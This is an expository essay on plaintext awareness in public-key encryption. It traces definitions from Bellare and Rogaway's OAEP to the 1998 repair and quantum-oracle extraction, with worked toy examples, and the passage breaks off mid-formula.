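# Plaintext awareness: defining when an adversary knows the message inside a ciphertext it produces

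## What it means to say that an algorithm knows something

Plaintext awareness is a property of some public-key encryption schemes that means nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside it. Bellare and Rogaway introduced the idea in *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994) as a tool for proving that a scheme withstands an attacker who can get the holder of the secret key to decrypt strings of the attacker's choosing. Dent (2006), in *The Cramer-Shoup Encryption Scheme Is Plaintext Aware in the Standard Model*, calls it "a simple concept with a difficult explanation", and most of the difficulty is in defining "knowing". The attacker is an algorithm, and nobody can ask it what it believes, so a definition has to replace "knows" with something a mathematician can check. Cryptographers took about ten years and several attempts to find replacements that worked.

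In public-key encryption, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message (the plaintext) into a string called the ciphertext, and a secret key, which the user needs to decrypt it. The encryption algorithm draws random bits, which cryptographers call its coins, so the same message yields a different ciphertext each time. Without coins, an eavesdropper who suspected that the message was "yes" could encrypt "yes" under the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext. The decryption algorithm either returns a message or rejects the string as malformed, and a ciphertext is valid if the algorithm accepts it.

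### Attacks with a decryption oracle

The weakest adversary worth considering is an eavesdropper with a public key and a ciphertext. A stronger one can also have strings of its choice decrypted. Cryptographers model this with a decryption oracle, which decrypts anything the adversary sends except the ciphertext under attack. Without that exception, the adversary could simply request the message. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) gives an example in which the exception offers no protection.

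A new scheme can be built from any secure scheme by using the old one to encrypt the message, then its complement (the same string with every bit flipped), and sending the two results side by side. Decryption uses the first half and ignores the second. If the message is 1011, the first half of the ciphertext encrypts 1011 and the second half encrypts 0100. An attacker who intercepts the ciphertext can't read either half, but can swap them. The result is a new, valid ciphertext of 0100, so the decryption oracle decrypts it. The attacker then flips the four bits to recover the message.

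A scheme that allows this is malleable, meaning someone can change a ciphertext into another whose message has a known relation to the original message. The attacker in the example also produced a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside it, which plaintext awareness is meant to rule out.

To say precisely what a scheme withstands, cryptographers describe a game. A challenger generates a pair of keys and hands over the public one. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one of them at random, encrypts it and returns the result, the challenge ciphertext. The attacker then has to say which message it holds. Blind guessing wins half the time, so Bellare and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as

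2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1,

which is 0 for a blind guesser and 1 for an attacker that never errs. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a polynomial running time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/k^c for every constant c, where k is the security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys).

Three versions of the game differ only in the help that the attacker gets:

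- IND-CPA: the attacker has the public key and nothing else.
- IND-CCA1: the attacker also has a decryption oracle, but loses it when the challenge ciphertext arrives.
- IND-CCA2: the attacker keeps the oracle to the end, and the oracle refuses only the challenge ciphertext itself.

The doubled scheme is not IND-CCA2 secure, because an attacker can submit the swapped challenge for decryption and win every time. But Bellare and colleagues prove that it is IND-CCA1 secure whenever the original scheme is. In the IND-CCA1 game, the attacker loses access to decryption before it receives the challenge, so it cannot submit a swapped version.

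In the IND-CCA2 game, the adversary can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it is attacking. Bellare and colleagues concede that this looks artificial if taken literally, but they point out that protocols for exchanging session keys create just such a setting. They also cite Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA PKCS #1, a popular encryption format that turned out not to meet even IND-CCA1.

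### Making the oracle useless

A proof of IND-CCA2 security usually runs a hypothetical successful attacker and uses its success to do something that everyone believes to be infeasible. This is awkward because the attacker sends queries to a decryption oracle, and whoever runs the attacker must answer them without the secret key. Many of the queries may be trivial. For example, the attacker may encrypt "hello" in the ordinary way and submit the result for decryption. Birkett and Dent (2014), in *Security Models and Proof Strategies for Plaintext-Aware Encryption*, observe that such a query doesn't help the attacker, yet a wrong answer to it would reveal that the oracle is fake.

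Plaintext awareness is meant to make every query by an efficient attacker trivial, so that the oracle's answers add nothing to what the attacker already has. The intended proof starts with an attacker A that wins the IND-CCA2 game and builds a second attacker A′ that has no oracle and runs A as a subroutine. Whenever A submits a ciphertext, A′ has to supply the message. If A knows the message, A′ can extract it from A and return it as the oracle would. A cannot tell the difference and still wins, so A′ wins the IND-CPA game. A scheme that is both IND-CPA secure and plaintext aware should therefore be IND-CCA2 secure. Rejections also carry information, so an attacker that submits an invalid ciphertext should know that it is invalid.

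This argument does not cover the challenge ciphertext, which the attacker did not make and whose message it does not know. An attacker on the doubled scheme could know every message it encrypts itself and still win by rearranging the challenge ciphertext. The 1994 definition left this gap open, and the 1998 repair was meant to close it. But the argument also depends on the phrase "get it out of A", which needs to be defined first.

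### Knowledge as what one could extract

Cryptographers normally say that an algorithm knows a value if one could alter the algorithm to output that value without adding much more computation. Birkett and Dent illustrate this with a group (a set of elements that one can multiply) and a generator g, an element whose powers include every element of the group. Suppose an algorithm receives g and g^x, where x is random. Computing x from g^x is the discrete logarithm problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, the algorithm does not know x, because no efficient alteration of it will output x. It does know g^(x+1), because it can compute this value with one extra multiplication, g^x · g.

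For example, suppose we work modulo 11 with g = 2, and g^x = 9. Doubling 9 and subtracting 11 gives 7, which is g^(x+1). To find x itself, we have to search for the power of 2 that leaves remainder 9, which takes at most ten tries and gives x = 6. In a group with 2^256 elements, trial and error is infeasible, but computing g^(x+1) from g^x still takes only one multiplication.

This differs from the everyday meaning of the word. The algorithm counts as knowing g^(x+1) even if it never computed that value and threw its input away unread. It does not count as knowing x, although g and g^x together determine x completely. An algorithm knows a value if that value can be computed efficiently from what the algorithm has. Without a limit on computation, every algorithm would know x, because brute force would find it. The definition also needs x to be random. For any fixed x, some program has that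 number written into it, so a claim about knowledge only has content if the altered algorithm succeeds on values that nobody fixed in advance. The claim that an algorithm does *not* know x rests on the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard.

The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) asked how much the verifier learns beyond the truth of the statement. They answered that it learns nothing more if it could have generated, alone and in polynomial time, something indistinguishable from its view, which is everything it saw. They required an honest verifier's view to include its own coin flips.

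Their example shows that what a conversation reveals can depend on whether we count the verifier's private random choices along with the messages. Let n be a composite number. The verifier picks a random x and sends x² modulo n, and the prover replies with a random square root y of that number. The messages alone reveal nothing about the factors of n, because anyone can produce a square and one of its roots by choosing the root first. But the verifier also has x, which can let it factor n. With n = 15 and x = 2, the prover receives 4 and may return 2, 7, 8 or 13. If it returns 7, the verifier computes the greatest common divisor of 2 + 7 and 15, which is 3, a factor of n. The reply 8 gives the factor 5 in the same way, so the verifier succeeds half the time.

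Feige, Fiat and Shamir, in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, moved from proofs that a statement is true to proofs that the prover knows something, so that people could identify themselves by demonstrating knowledge. In 1987, Tompa and Woll studied what they called proofs of possession of information. Bellare and Rogaway trace the ideas behind their definition to these two papers and to the work of Goldwasser and colleagues.

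A protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues illustrates extraction. A prover must convince a verifier that a number y has a square root modulo n. The prover sends a random square u, and the verifier replies with a random bit. On 0 the prover must return a root of u, and on 1 a root of u·y. If y has no root, the prover can satisfy at most one of these requests, so it fails half the time, and m rounds expose it except with probability 2^−m. Now suppose someone runs the prover on their own machine. After it sends u, they request the first root and call it a. They then reset the prover to the moment after it sent u, request the second root and call it b. Since a² = u and b² = u·y, the quotient b/a is a square root of y. A prover that can answer either request therefore knows a root of y, in the sense that its own answers yield one. The real verifier cannot reset the prover, so it gets only one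 answer for each u and learns nothing about the root.

*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) generalizes this idea by saying that a prover knows something if it "can be modified" to output it. The modification is an efficient algorithm, called the knowledge extractor, that runs the prover as a subroutine. This extractor is universal, meaning that the same algorithm works for every prover. The definition in the g^(x+1) example is looser because it allows each algorithm its own altered version. Definitions of plaintext awareness have used both kinds, and the choice between them changes what one can prove.

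Bellare and Goldreich also found a fault in the earlier definitions, those of Feige and colleagues and of Tompa and Woll. These required extraction only from provers that convince the verifier with probability above some fixed 1/n^c, where n here is the length of the input. But a prover might succeed with probability 1/n on infinitely many inputs, 1/n² on infinitely many others, 1/n³ on infinitely many more, and so on. No fixed c covers all of these probabilities, and they are not negligible, so the definitions left out a case that needed to be covered. Under the new definition, the extractor always succeeds, but its average running time may grow as the prover's probability of convincing the verifier falls.

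Bellare and Goldreich wanted a definition of knowledge partly because of an earlier design for encryption that resists decryption-oracle attacks. In that design, the receiver decrypts a ciphertext only for a party who first proves, through an interactive protocol, that it already knows the message. Bellare and Goldreich believed the scheme was secure, but complained that its security had been "hand-waved" because the available definitions could not support a proof. Plaintext awareness aims for the same effect without interaction, so the ability to produce a valid ciphertext must be enough evidence that the party knows the message.

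### What the extractor may see

Without interaction, the extractor can't use its best method, which is to send a bit, read the answer, reset the algorithm and send another bit. It has to work from other information.

The obvious definition requires an extractor to recover the message from the ciphertext and the public key. Dent points out that any scheme meeting this definition (in the ordinary setting, without idealised hash functions) fails IND-CPA. To see why, consider an adversary that picks a random message and encrypts it honestly. By assumption, some extractor recovers the message from the ciphertext, which means it can decrypt without the secret key. An attacker in the IND-CPA game can then choose two random messages, run that extractor on the challenge ciphertext and see which message comes out. Allowing each adversary its own extractor does not help, because the extractor for the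 honest encrypter is enough to break the scheme.

So the extractor must receive more input, but not too much. If it had the secret key, the ordinary decryption algorithm would serve as the extractor for every adversary. Every scheme, including the doubled one, would then count as plaintext aware, and the definition would not test what the adversary knows.

The proof sketched above suggests what an extractor should be allowed to use. A′ runs A as a subroutine, so it can record whatever A does, but it has no secret key. A′ can therefore use an extractor that needs only such a record. The same consideration rules out the shortcut of attaching to each ciphertext a non-interactive proof that the sender knows the message. Bellare and colleagues note that in the known version of such proofs, the extractor relies on controlling a random string that all parties share. In plaintext awareness, the extractor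 receives a public key that has already been generated and cannot change any part of it.

The contents of the record depend on the setting. The random oracle model treats hash functions, which scramble a string into a value of fixed length, as truly random functions that every party, honest or not, must query. Bellare and Rogaway grant that a proof in this model is not a proof about a scheme with a real hash function, but they think it is far better than designing without any proof. The standard model has no random oracles, and everyone computes hash values privately. A proof in the standard model applies to the scheme as people would run it, but the extractor has no list of queries to read.

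The first definition, introduced with the encryption method now called OAEP, gave the extractor the adversary's hash queries, and the 2004 definitions gave it the adversary's random coins. Someone who receives a ciphertext from a stranger has neither record, so an extractor that needs one does not threaten the secrecy of other people's messages.

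## The first definition: Bellare and Rogaway's OAEP, 1994

Bellare and Rogaway defined plaintext awareness while working on a practical problem. In the early 1990s, software that used RSA, the best-known public-key method, mixed the message with some random bits and applied the RSA function once to the result. This was fast and kept ciphertexts short, but nobody had proved that it hid the message. Schemes with proofs were slower or produced longer ciphertexts, and Bellare and Rogaway expected practitioners to stay with the unproven methods until a proven one was as fast and kept ciphertexts as short. They designed OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding) to be such a method. They called it "optimal" because the message can be almost as long as the ciphertext.

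A trapdoor permutation, such as the RSA function, is a function f that maps the k-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Anyone with the public key can compute f, but only the holder of the secret key can efficiently invert it. Sending f(x) as the encryption of x would be insecure, because it uses no randomness and because a function that is hard to invert may still reveal part of its input. For example, a function that copies the first half of its input and applies RSA to the second half is hard to invert, but anyone can read half the message. OAEP therefore scrambles the message before applying f.

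### The construction

The scheme uses two public hash functions, G and H, which the proofs treat as random oracles. It has two length parameters, k0 and k1, and encrypts messages of n = k − k0 − k1 bits. To encrypt x, the sender does the following:

1. Pick a random string r of k0 bits.
2. Append k1 zeros to x and compute s = (x ‖ 00…0) ⊕ G(r).
3. Compute t = r ⊕ H(s).
4. Send y = f(s ‖ t).

The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ (XOR) compares them bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so the receiver can undo the steps in reverse order. They invert f to get s and t, compute r = t ⊕ H(s), and then compute s ⊕ G(r), which should be the message followed by k1 zeros. The receiver accepts the message if the zeros are there and otherwise rejects the ciphertext.

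A toy version has a 4-bit message, k1 = 2 and k0 = 3. Let x = 1011 and r = 010, and suppose G(010) = 011010. Then s = 101100 ⊕ 011010 = 110110. If H(110110) = 111, then t = 010 ⊕ 111 = 101, and the sender applies f to 110110101. The receiver recovers r as 101 ⊕ 111 = 010 and computes 110110 ⊕ 011010 = 101100. The last two bits are zeros, so the message is 1011.

G(r) masks the message, and H(s) masks r. An attacker who is missing even one bit of s cannot compute H(s), so they know nothing about r and cannot remove G(r) from the message. An attacker who has s but not all of t is also missing r. To learn anything about the message, an attacker must therefore invert f to recover its whole input. Bellare and Rogaway turned this intuition into a proof that OAEP is IND-CPA secure in the random oracle model if f is hard to invert.

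That proof does not need the zeros, and Bellare and Rogaway first present a basic scheme without them. In the basic scheme, every k-bit string is a valid ciphertext, because the receiver can run the steps backwards on any string and get some message. Anyone can therefore produce a valid ciphertext without knowing its message by choosing k bits at random. With the zeros, a random string is valid with probability only about 2^−k1. To do better than chance, an adversary must know G(r), which it can learn only by querying G.

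A scheme can resist decryption-oracle attacks without this kind of check. Phan and Pointcheval's *Chosen-Ciphertext Security without Redundancy* builds an encryption scheme from any trapdoor permutation that is hard to invert, and every ciphertext in the scheme is valid. The scheme is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack in an idealised model with a random permutation. But it can't be plaintext aware, because someone can pick a ciphertext at random without knowing what it decrypts to. So plaintext awareness is one way to get chosen-ciphertext security, but it isn't required.

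### Knowledge as an entry in a log

The definition concerns an adversary B, the ciphertext creator, which receives the public key, queries G and H as often as it likes and outputs one string y. While B runs, someone records every query and its answer. The plaintext extractor K then receives three things: the public key, the string y and the log. K is a (t, ε)-plaintext extractor for B if it runs in at most t steps and

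Pr[K(public key, y, log) ≠ decryption of y] ≤ ε,

where the probability covers the choice of keys, the random functions G and H, and the coins of the algorithms. If y is invalid, K must reject it.

K does not receive the secret key and cannot query G or H. Bellare and Rogaway point out that querying them would not help K, because the values B never queried are random anyway. They also withhold B's coins from K, though they could have supplied them. OAEP meets the definition without the coins, and the result is stronger when the extractor needs less information.

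For OAEP, the extractor is short. For each string g in the log of G and each string h in the log of H, it:

- computes the candidate input w = h ‖ (g ⊕ H(h));
- applies f to w and compares the result with y;
- if they match, computes h ⊕ G(g) and checks that the last k1 bits are zeros.

If a pair passes both tests, K outputs the first n bits of h ⊕ G(g); otherwise it rejects. K uses the log to guess possible inputs to f and then computes f forwards, which anyone can do, so it never inverts f.

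Suppose that the creator in the toy example made one extra query to each function, G(111) and H(000111), and that the second returned 001. The extractor then has four pairs to try:

| Query to G | Query to H | Candidate input to f | Matches y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 110110 | 110110101 | yes |
| 111 | 110110 | 110110000 | no |
| 010 | 000111 | 000111011 | no |
| 111 | 000111 | 000111110 | no |

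The first pair gives 110110 ⊕ 011010 = 101100, and K outputs 1011.

Under this definition, a creator knows its message if the r and s behind the ciphertext are both among the strings it sent to the hash functions. This is a narrower test than the ones used for interactive proofs, where the extractor may run the prover, reset it and query it again. Bellare and Rogaway's theorem would allow the extractor K to run the creator B, but the extractor in their proof only reads the log of B's hash queries. This extractor is universal, meaning that the same procedure works for every creator.

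### Why the extractor is almost always right

Any string y determines a particular s, t and r, whether or not the creator has worked them out. The proof considers three cases.

If r and s are both in the log, K tries that pair and gets the same result as the receiver would.

If r is not in the log, K rejects. This is a mistake only if y is valid. But the creator never queried G at r, so G(r) is random and independent of s. The last k1 bits of s ⊕ G(r) are therefore all zeros, as validity requires, with probability 2^−k1.

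If r is in the log but s is not, K also rejects, possibly wrongly. But H(s) is random when s is not in the log, so r = t ⊕ H(s) is a uniformly random string of k0 bits. The probability that r matches one of the creator's q_gen queries to G is at most q_gen · 2^−k0.

Adding these up gives the theorem's bound on the error:

ε ≤ q_gen · 2^−k0 + 2^−k1.

The number of queries to H, q_hash, appears in the running time but not in the error. K may have to try every pair, which takes roughly q_gen · q_hash evaluations of f.

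This argument doesn't assume that f is hard to invert. If f returned its input unchanged, the scheme would hide nothing, but the extractor would still work with the same error bound. This is why Bellare and Rogaway need a separate theorem for secrecy.

### The cost at real key sizes

Bellare and Rogaway give a sample version with RSA, which uses k0 = k1 = 128. It adds two 32-bit fields, one for the length of the message and one whose use they leave open, so the overhead is 320 bits. They require a modulus (the large public number in an RSA key) of at least 512 bits, which leaves room for a 192-bit message, enough for three 64-bit keys. Their 1993 scheme, which they proved secure against chosen-ciphertext attack in the random oracle model, sends the message and a check value alongside the output of f. With the same sizes, its ciphertext would be 512 + 192 + 128 = 832 bits long, compared with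 512 for OAEP.

The sample version builds both G and H from the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), a US government standard. It uses different starting values to make them behave as separate functions, and it keeps only half of each 160-bit output because Bellare and Rogaway did not think the full output imitated a random function well. The theorem applies to this version only to the extent that the functions built from SHA behave like random ones.

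Attackers can run SHA on their own machines, so the number of queries may be very large. Suppose a creator makes 2^60 queries to each function. The error is then at most 2^60 · 2^−128 + 2^−128, or about 2^−68. But the extractor may have to evaluate f for 2^60 · 2^60 = 2^120 pairs, which is 2^59 times the creator's total number of hash queries.

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the key. K meets this standard, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. But Bellare and Rogaway wanted to draw conclusions about specific key lengths, such as 512 bits, so they stated their results with exact running times and probabilities.

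By that standard, an extractor that takes 2^120 steps is too slow to be evidence that the ciphertext's creator knew the plaintext. Pointcheval (2002), in *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA*, put the work needed to factor a 1024-bit modulus at just over 2^70, and anyone who factors the modulus can compute the secret key. In 2^120 steps, an extractor could therefore factor the modulus and decrypt the ciphertext without using the log. It could do this for any encryption scheme based on 1024-bit RSA, including the basic scheme without zeros, which is not plaintext aware in any useful sense.

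The bound is still meaningful for adversaries that make fewer queries. If the creator makes 2^30 queries to each function, K needs about 2^60 evaluations, which is less work than factoring. The two take roughly equal work at 2^35 queries to each function. The bound is also more useful with longer keys. By Pointcheval's figures, a modulus somewhat longer than 4096 bits takes more than 2^150 steps to factor, so 2^120 evaluations by K would be far less work than breaking the key.

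The secrecy theorem has the same weakness. It converts a successful attacker into an algorithm that inverts f, which also tries every pair of queries. Bellare and Rogaway left open whether another scheme could reduce this work to q_gen + q_hash.

*OAEP Reconsidered* (Shoup, 2001) describes a variant, OAEP+, with a faster extractor. OAEP+ replaces the zeros with a hash of r and x. Each query to this third hash function contains both r and x, so the extractor can compute the matching s and look it up instead of trying every combination. It needs at most one evaluation of f per query, or 2^60 in the example. But the reduction in Shoup's secrecy proof still takes quadratic time, and he concedes that it is too loose to guarantee much security for 1024-bit keys in general.

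### The claim about chosen-ciphertext attacks

Bellare and Rogaway wrote that in the random oracle model any plaintext-aware scheme is non-malleable and secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. They left out the proofs, saying that "the intuition is quite clear". The intuition is that the decryption oracle would be useless to the attacker.

Shoup accepts the proof that OAEP is plaintext aware in the 1994 sense, and says that IND-CCA1 security follows trivially. This needs checking mainly because the definition covers a creator that outputs one ciphertext, whereas an attacker may submit many, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. Up to its first query to the decryption oracle, the attacker is a creator that has output one string, so K can answer from the log. Up to the second query, the attacker and K together form another creator that outputs one string, and K adds no hash queries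 of its own, so the same error bound applies. The same argument covers each later query, and the error bounds add up. With 2^60 queries to each hash function and 2^30 decryptions, the chance that K gives any wrong answer is at most about 2^30 · 2^−68 = 2^−38.

The extractor also needs more time or memory. Shoup notes that it must either go through all the pairs again for each decryption or store them in a table, which in this example would have 2^120 entries.

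Bellare and Rogaway didn't specify whether the attacker keeps its decryption oracle after receiving the challenge ciphertext. If it does, the argument above fails, because the 1994 definition gives the creator no ciphertexts made by anyone else. For several years, most cryptographers still believed that OAEP was secure against such an attacker (IND-CCA2 secure), and it became the industry standard for RSA encryption. Shoup later showed that OAEP's IND-CCA2 security could not be proved in general.

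### Without a log to read

The definition depends on the query log, which does not exist in the standard model. Bellare and Rogaway thought a standard-model definition was "easily obtained", and said that for it they "would definitely allow" the extractor to see the creator's coins.

The coins are a reasonable substitute in one respect, because someone who has the creator's program, its input and its coins can rerun the program and recover everything the creator computed. But the OAEP extractor's task is easier. The values it needs are queries to two particular functions, and a simple test identifies the right pair. A record of everything an arbitrary program did doesn't indicate which values matter, and the program may never have written r or the message down in a recognisable form.

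Defining plaintext awareness was harder than Bellare and Rogaway expected. Birkett and Dent write that watching hash queries has no obvious counterpart in the standard model. Bellare and Rogaway left open whether anyone could build a plaintext-aware scheme in the standard model from a standard complexity assumption.

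## The repaired definition: ciphertexts the adversary did not make, 1998

The 1994 definition gives only IND-CCA1 security, as Birkett and Dent note, because the adversary in it receives no ciphertexts from anyone else. A real attacker may have intercepted some, and the attacker's log lacks the hash queries used to make them, because other people made those queries.

Applying the doubling trick to OAEP shows why the omission matters. The 1994 extractor still works on the doubled scheme, because it can ignore the second half of the ciphertext, as the receiver does, and search the log for the queries used to make the first half. The doubled scheme is also IND-CPA secure if OAEP is. But swapping the halves turns a ciphertext into a valid ciphertext of the complement of the message. A scheme can therefore meet the 1994 definition and still be malleable, contrary to what Bellare and Rogaway claimed.

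### The encryption oracle

In 1998, Bellare and colleagues repaired the definition by giving the adversary an encryption oracle, which takes a message and returns an encryption of it. The adversary could already encrypt messages with the public key, but the hash queries it made to do so went into its log. The oracle's hash queries stay out of that log, so the adversary can now obtain a ciphertext without giving the extractor a record of how it was made. An eavesdropper likewise holds ciphertexts that someone else made.

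The definition describes the following experiment, in which H stands for all the scheme's random oracles:

1. A challenger picks H at random and generates a pair of keys.
2. The adversary B receives the public key and may query H and the encryption oracle.
3. The challenger keeps two lists. One holds B's queries to H with their answers, and the other, C, holds the ciphertexts that B received from the encryption oracle. Neither list includes the messages that B sent to that oracle.
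4. B outputs a string y, which must not be on the list C.
5. The extractor K receives both lists, y and the public key. It succeeds if its output equals the decryption of y, so it must reject y if y is invalid.

K is a λ(k)-extractor if it runs in polynomial time and succeeds with probability at least λ(k) for every adversary B, where k is the security parameter. A scheme is plaintext aware if it is IND-CPA secure and has a λ(k)-extractor for which 1 − λ(k) is negligible. The same extractor must work for every B and has no access to B's program. The definition requires IND-CPA security separately because, as with OAEP, extraction alone doesn't guarantee secrecy.

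Without the ban in step 4, no scheme could meet the definition. B could request an encryption of a random message and output the ciphertext it received. K would then have to decrypt that ciphertext without a useful log, and an attacker could use K to decrypt anything. The ban does little harm, because the decryption oracle in the IND-CCA2 game does not decrypt the challenge ciphertext anyway.

Leaving B's messages off the lists makes K's task harder, since B may have information that K lacks. The definition omits them because K will later have to work alongside a challenge ciphertext, and whoever runs K then won't know which of the two messages the challenge contains.

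The doubled scheme fails the new test, whatever scheme it starts from. Suppose B obtains an encryption of 1011, swaps its two halves and outputs the result. This string is new, so the ban doesn't apply, and K must return 0100. K has only the public key, the original ciphertext and the swapped one, all of which an eavesdropper also has. If K succeeded, the eavesdropper could run it, flip the four bits of its answer and read the message, so the scheme would not be IND-CPA secure.

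### From extraction to chosen-ciphertext security

Bellare and colleagues prove that every scheme that is plaintext aware in this sense is IND-CCA2 secure. Their proof follows the plan for which plaintext awareness was invented. An IND-CPA attacker A′ runs an IND-CCA2 attacker A and uses K to answer A's decryption queries. A′ forwards A's hash queries to H and records them with their answers for K to read. The list C that A′ gives to K is empty before the challenge arrives and afterwards contains only the challenge ciphertext.

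As in the IND-CCA1 argument for the 1994 definition, the proof uses a chain of adversaries, B1 to Bq, one for each of A's q decryption queries. Bi runs A, uses K to answer the first i − 1 queries and outputs the i-th ciphertext.

Under the 1994 definition, the chain fails when A receives the challenge, because each later Bi has to supply A with a challenge ciphertext. If Bi made one itself, the hash queries behind it would go into the log. K would then see queries that A′ doesn't have, since A′ receives its challenge from outside, so K's success with Bi would not show that it succeeds with A′. Under the 1998 definition, Bi picks one of A's two messages at random and sends it to the encryption oracle, so K sees the same kind of log with Bi as with A′. Each Bi needs the oracle at most once. The ban in step 4 is not a problem, because A may not submit the challenge ciphertext for decryption.

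K gives each wrong answer with probability at most 1 − λ, so the probability of any wrong answer among q queries is at most q(1 − λ). If all the answers are right, A behaves as it would with the real oracle. The factor of 2 in the definition of advantage doubles the loss:

advantage of A′ ≥ advantage of A − 2q(1 − λ).

A′ takes as long to run as A plus q runs of K. If A makes 1,000 decryption queries and has an advantage of 0.1, A′ needs an extractor that errs at most once in 40,000 runs to keep half of that advantage. If λ is 0.5, the loss is q, so the bound guarantees no advantage for A′ even when A makes only one query.

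An extractor that is right half the time is not enough here, because A′ generally can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and so can't rerun the extractor until it succeeds, as one could in many other settings. If anyone could check from the public key whether a ciphertext contains a given message, an attacker could test the challenge ciphertext against both messages and break IND-CPA. A, however, can notice a wrong reply when it submits an encryption of a message it chose.

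The theorem also supports the 1994 claim about malleability. Bellare and colleagues define non-malleability with a game in which the attacker chooses a distribution of messages and receives an encryption of a random message from it. The attacker then outputs other ciphertexts and a relation, and it succeeds if their messages bear that relation to the hidden message more often than to an independent random one. Such an attacker can be used to build another that wins the IND-CCA2 game. The new attacker draws two messages from the distribution, runs the non-malleability attacker on the challenge and has its output decrypted. If the decrypted messages bear the relation to the first message, it guesses the first, and otherwise it flips a coin. Its advantage is half the original attacker's. Plaintext awareness implies IND-CCA2 security, so it also implies non-malleability against an attacker with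 the same decryption oracle.

### A ciphertext in the public key

The converse is false. Bellare and colleagues take any IND-CCA2 secure scheme and change only how it generates keys. The new key generator picks a random k-bit string b, encrypts it to get a ciphertext a, and adds a to the public key and b to the secret key. Encryption and decryption do not use a or b.

The new scheme is still IND-CCA2 secure. Anyone attacking the old scheme can pick their own b, encrypt it and attach the result to the public key, so a successful attack on the new scheme gives an equally successful attack on the old one. The decryption oracle reveals b to anyone who submits a, but b is unrelated to anyone's messages.

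An adversary can copy a out of the public key and output it as a valid ciphertext. It makes no hash queries or calls to the encryption oracle, so both lists are empty, and an extractor for this adversary would have to find b from the public key alone. If such an extractor existed, an attacker on the original scheme could choose two random k-bit messages, receive the challenge ciphertext, put it in the place of a alongside the original public key, and run the extractor. The extractor's input would have exactly the distribution it was built for, so it would usually return the message inside the challenge. If the extractor succeeded 99% of the time, the attacker's advantage would be about 0.985. The original scheme is secure, so no such extractor exists.

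It seems right to reject the scheme rather than add a to the list of forbidden outputs. The adversary merely copied a, but it still doesn't know what the ciphertext contains. The example is contrived, but Phan and Pointcheval's scheme, in which every string is a valid ciphertext, is a more natural example of the same thing. Plaintext awareness is strictly stronger than IND-CCA2, the security it was meant to prove. It requires that an attacker learn nothing new from the decryption oracle, while IND-CCA2 requires only that whatever the attacker learns doesn't help with the challenge.

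Birkett and Dent list three ways to prove IND-CCA2 security for schemes that aren't plaintext aware. The first is to answer decryption queries using private information and show that the answers don't leak too much of the key. The second is to show that the scheme is plaintext aware for most ciphertexts and that an attacker is unlikely to find an exception. The third is to show that decrypting the exceptions reveals nothing about the challenge, as is the case for the ciphertext a.

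### Why the definition needs random oracles

If a scheme uses no random oracle, the log of hash queries is empty. When an adversary encrypts a message honestly, K must then find the plaintext from only the public key and the ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues observe that such a K is essentially a decryption box, so the scheme can't be IND-CPA secure.

Giving K the adversary's coins would not fix the problem with a universal extractor. For each string s, consider an adversary that XORs its coins with s and uses the result to choose and encrypt a random message. A universal K has to work for all of these adversaries, so it also works on average when s is random. The coins K sees are then independent of those that went into the ciphertext. K could do equally well with random bits that anyone can generate, so anyone could again use it to decrypt.

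In 1998, Bellare and colleagues left open whether a similar definition could work without random oracles. An extractor in the standard model has to depend on the adversary's program as well as its coins. Birkett and Dent describe this as the key insight behind the 2004 definitions, which could not treat the adversary as a black box.

An ordinary proof of knowledge doesn't meet the definition either. Two distinctions that Don, Fehr and colleagues (2021) draw between extractors in *Online-Extractability in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* help explain why. An extractor may rewind the adversary, as in the square-root protocol, or work from a single run, and it may answer during the run or only at the end. A′ needs an answer during the run, because A may stop if its decryption query goes unanswered. A ciphertext also involves no exchange of questions that an extractor could rewind and repeat.

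A non-interactive proof of knowledge avoids rewinding, but its extractor needs control of a shared random string, which K doesn't have. As a check, Bellare and colleagues also point out that these proofs don't use random oracles, so if attaching one to each ciphertext were enough, the definition could be met in the standard model.

### Query logs and quantum adversaries

The definition also assumes that someone can write down the adversary's queries. A quantum computer can apply a function in one step to a superposition, which is a weighted combination of many inputs. Measuring the result gives one of the inputs at random and destroys the rest. *Random Oracles in a Quantum World* (Boneh, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2010) argues that the random oracle model must allow queries in superposition, because a real hash function is public and an attacker can run it on a quantum computer. The paper lists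 extraction among the proof techniques that may no longer work, because the query that matters could be one of exponentially many in a superposition. Its example is the simulation of decryption queries for OAEP.

Measuring each query and recording the result would not work, because the adversary could notice. Suppose it submits an equal superposition of the inputs 0 and 1, and prepares the space for the answer in an equal superposition of all possible answers. XORing H(x) into that space only rearranges the answers, so an oracle that does not measure the query returns everything unchanged. If the input has been measured, it comes back as either 0 or 1, and the adversary can detect this half the time with a simple test. After 20 such queries, the probability that the measurements have gone undetected is about one in a million.

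In 2019, Mark Zhandry found a way around this, called the compressed oracle. As *Deniable Encryption in a Quantum World* (2021) explains, recording queries generally disturbs the algorithm, but it can be done when H is uniformly random. The oracle keeps a superposition of all possible functions in its own memory, with one cell for each input, instead of choosing H at the start. All the cells start in the same blank state, and a query to x can change only the cell for x. After q queries, at most q cells have changed in each branch of the superposition, so the oracle can store a short database of the changed cells. An adversary cannot distinguish this oracle from an ordinary one as long as nobody else touches the database.

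Unlike a classical log, which only grows, this database can lose entries. If a quantum adversary makes a query and then repeats it without keeping a copy of the answer, the second query cancels the first and the entry disappears. This loss does not hurt the extractor, because the adversary no longer has the answer.

Someone still has to read the database while the adversary is running, and reading it means measuring it. Don and colleagues show that a sufficiently narrow question does almost no harm. An example is whether the database contains an x for which x and H(x) together produce a given ciphertext. They compare asking the question just before a hash query with asking it just after, and bound the difference by

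8 · 2^(−ℓ/2) · √(2Γ),

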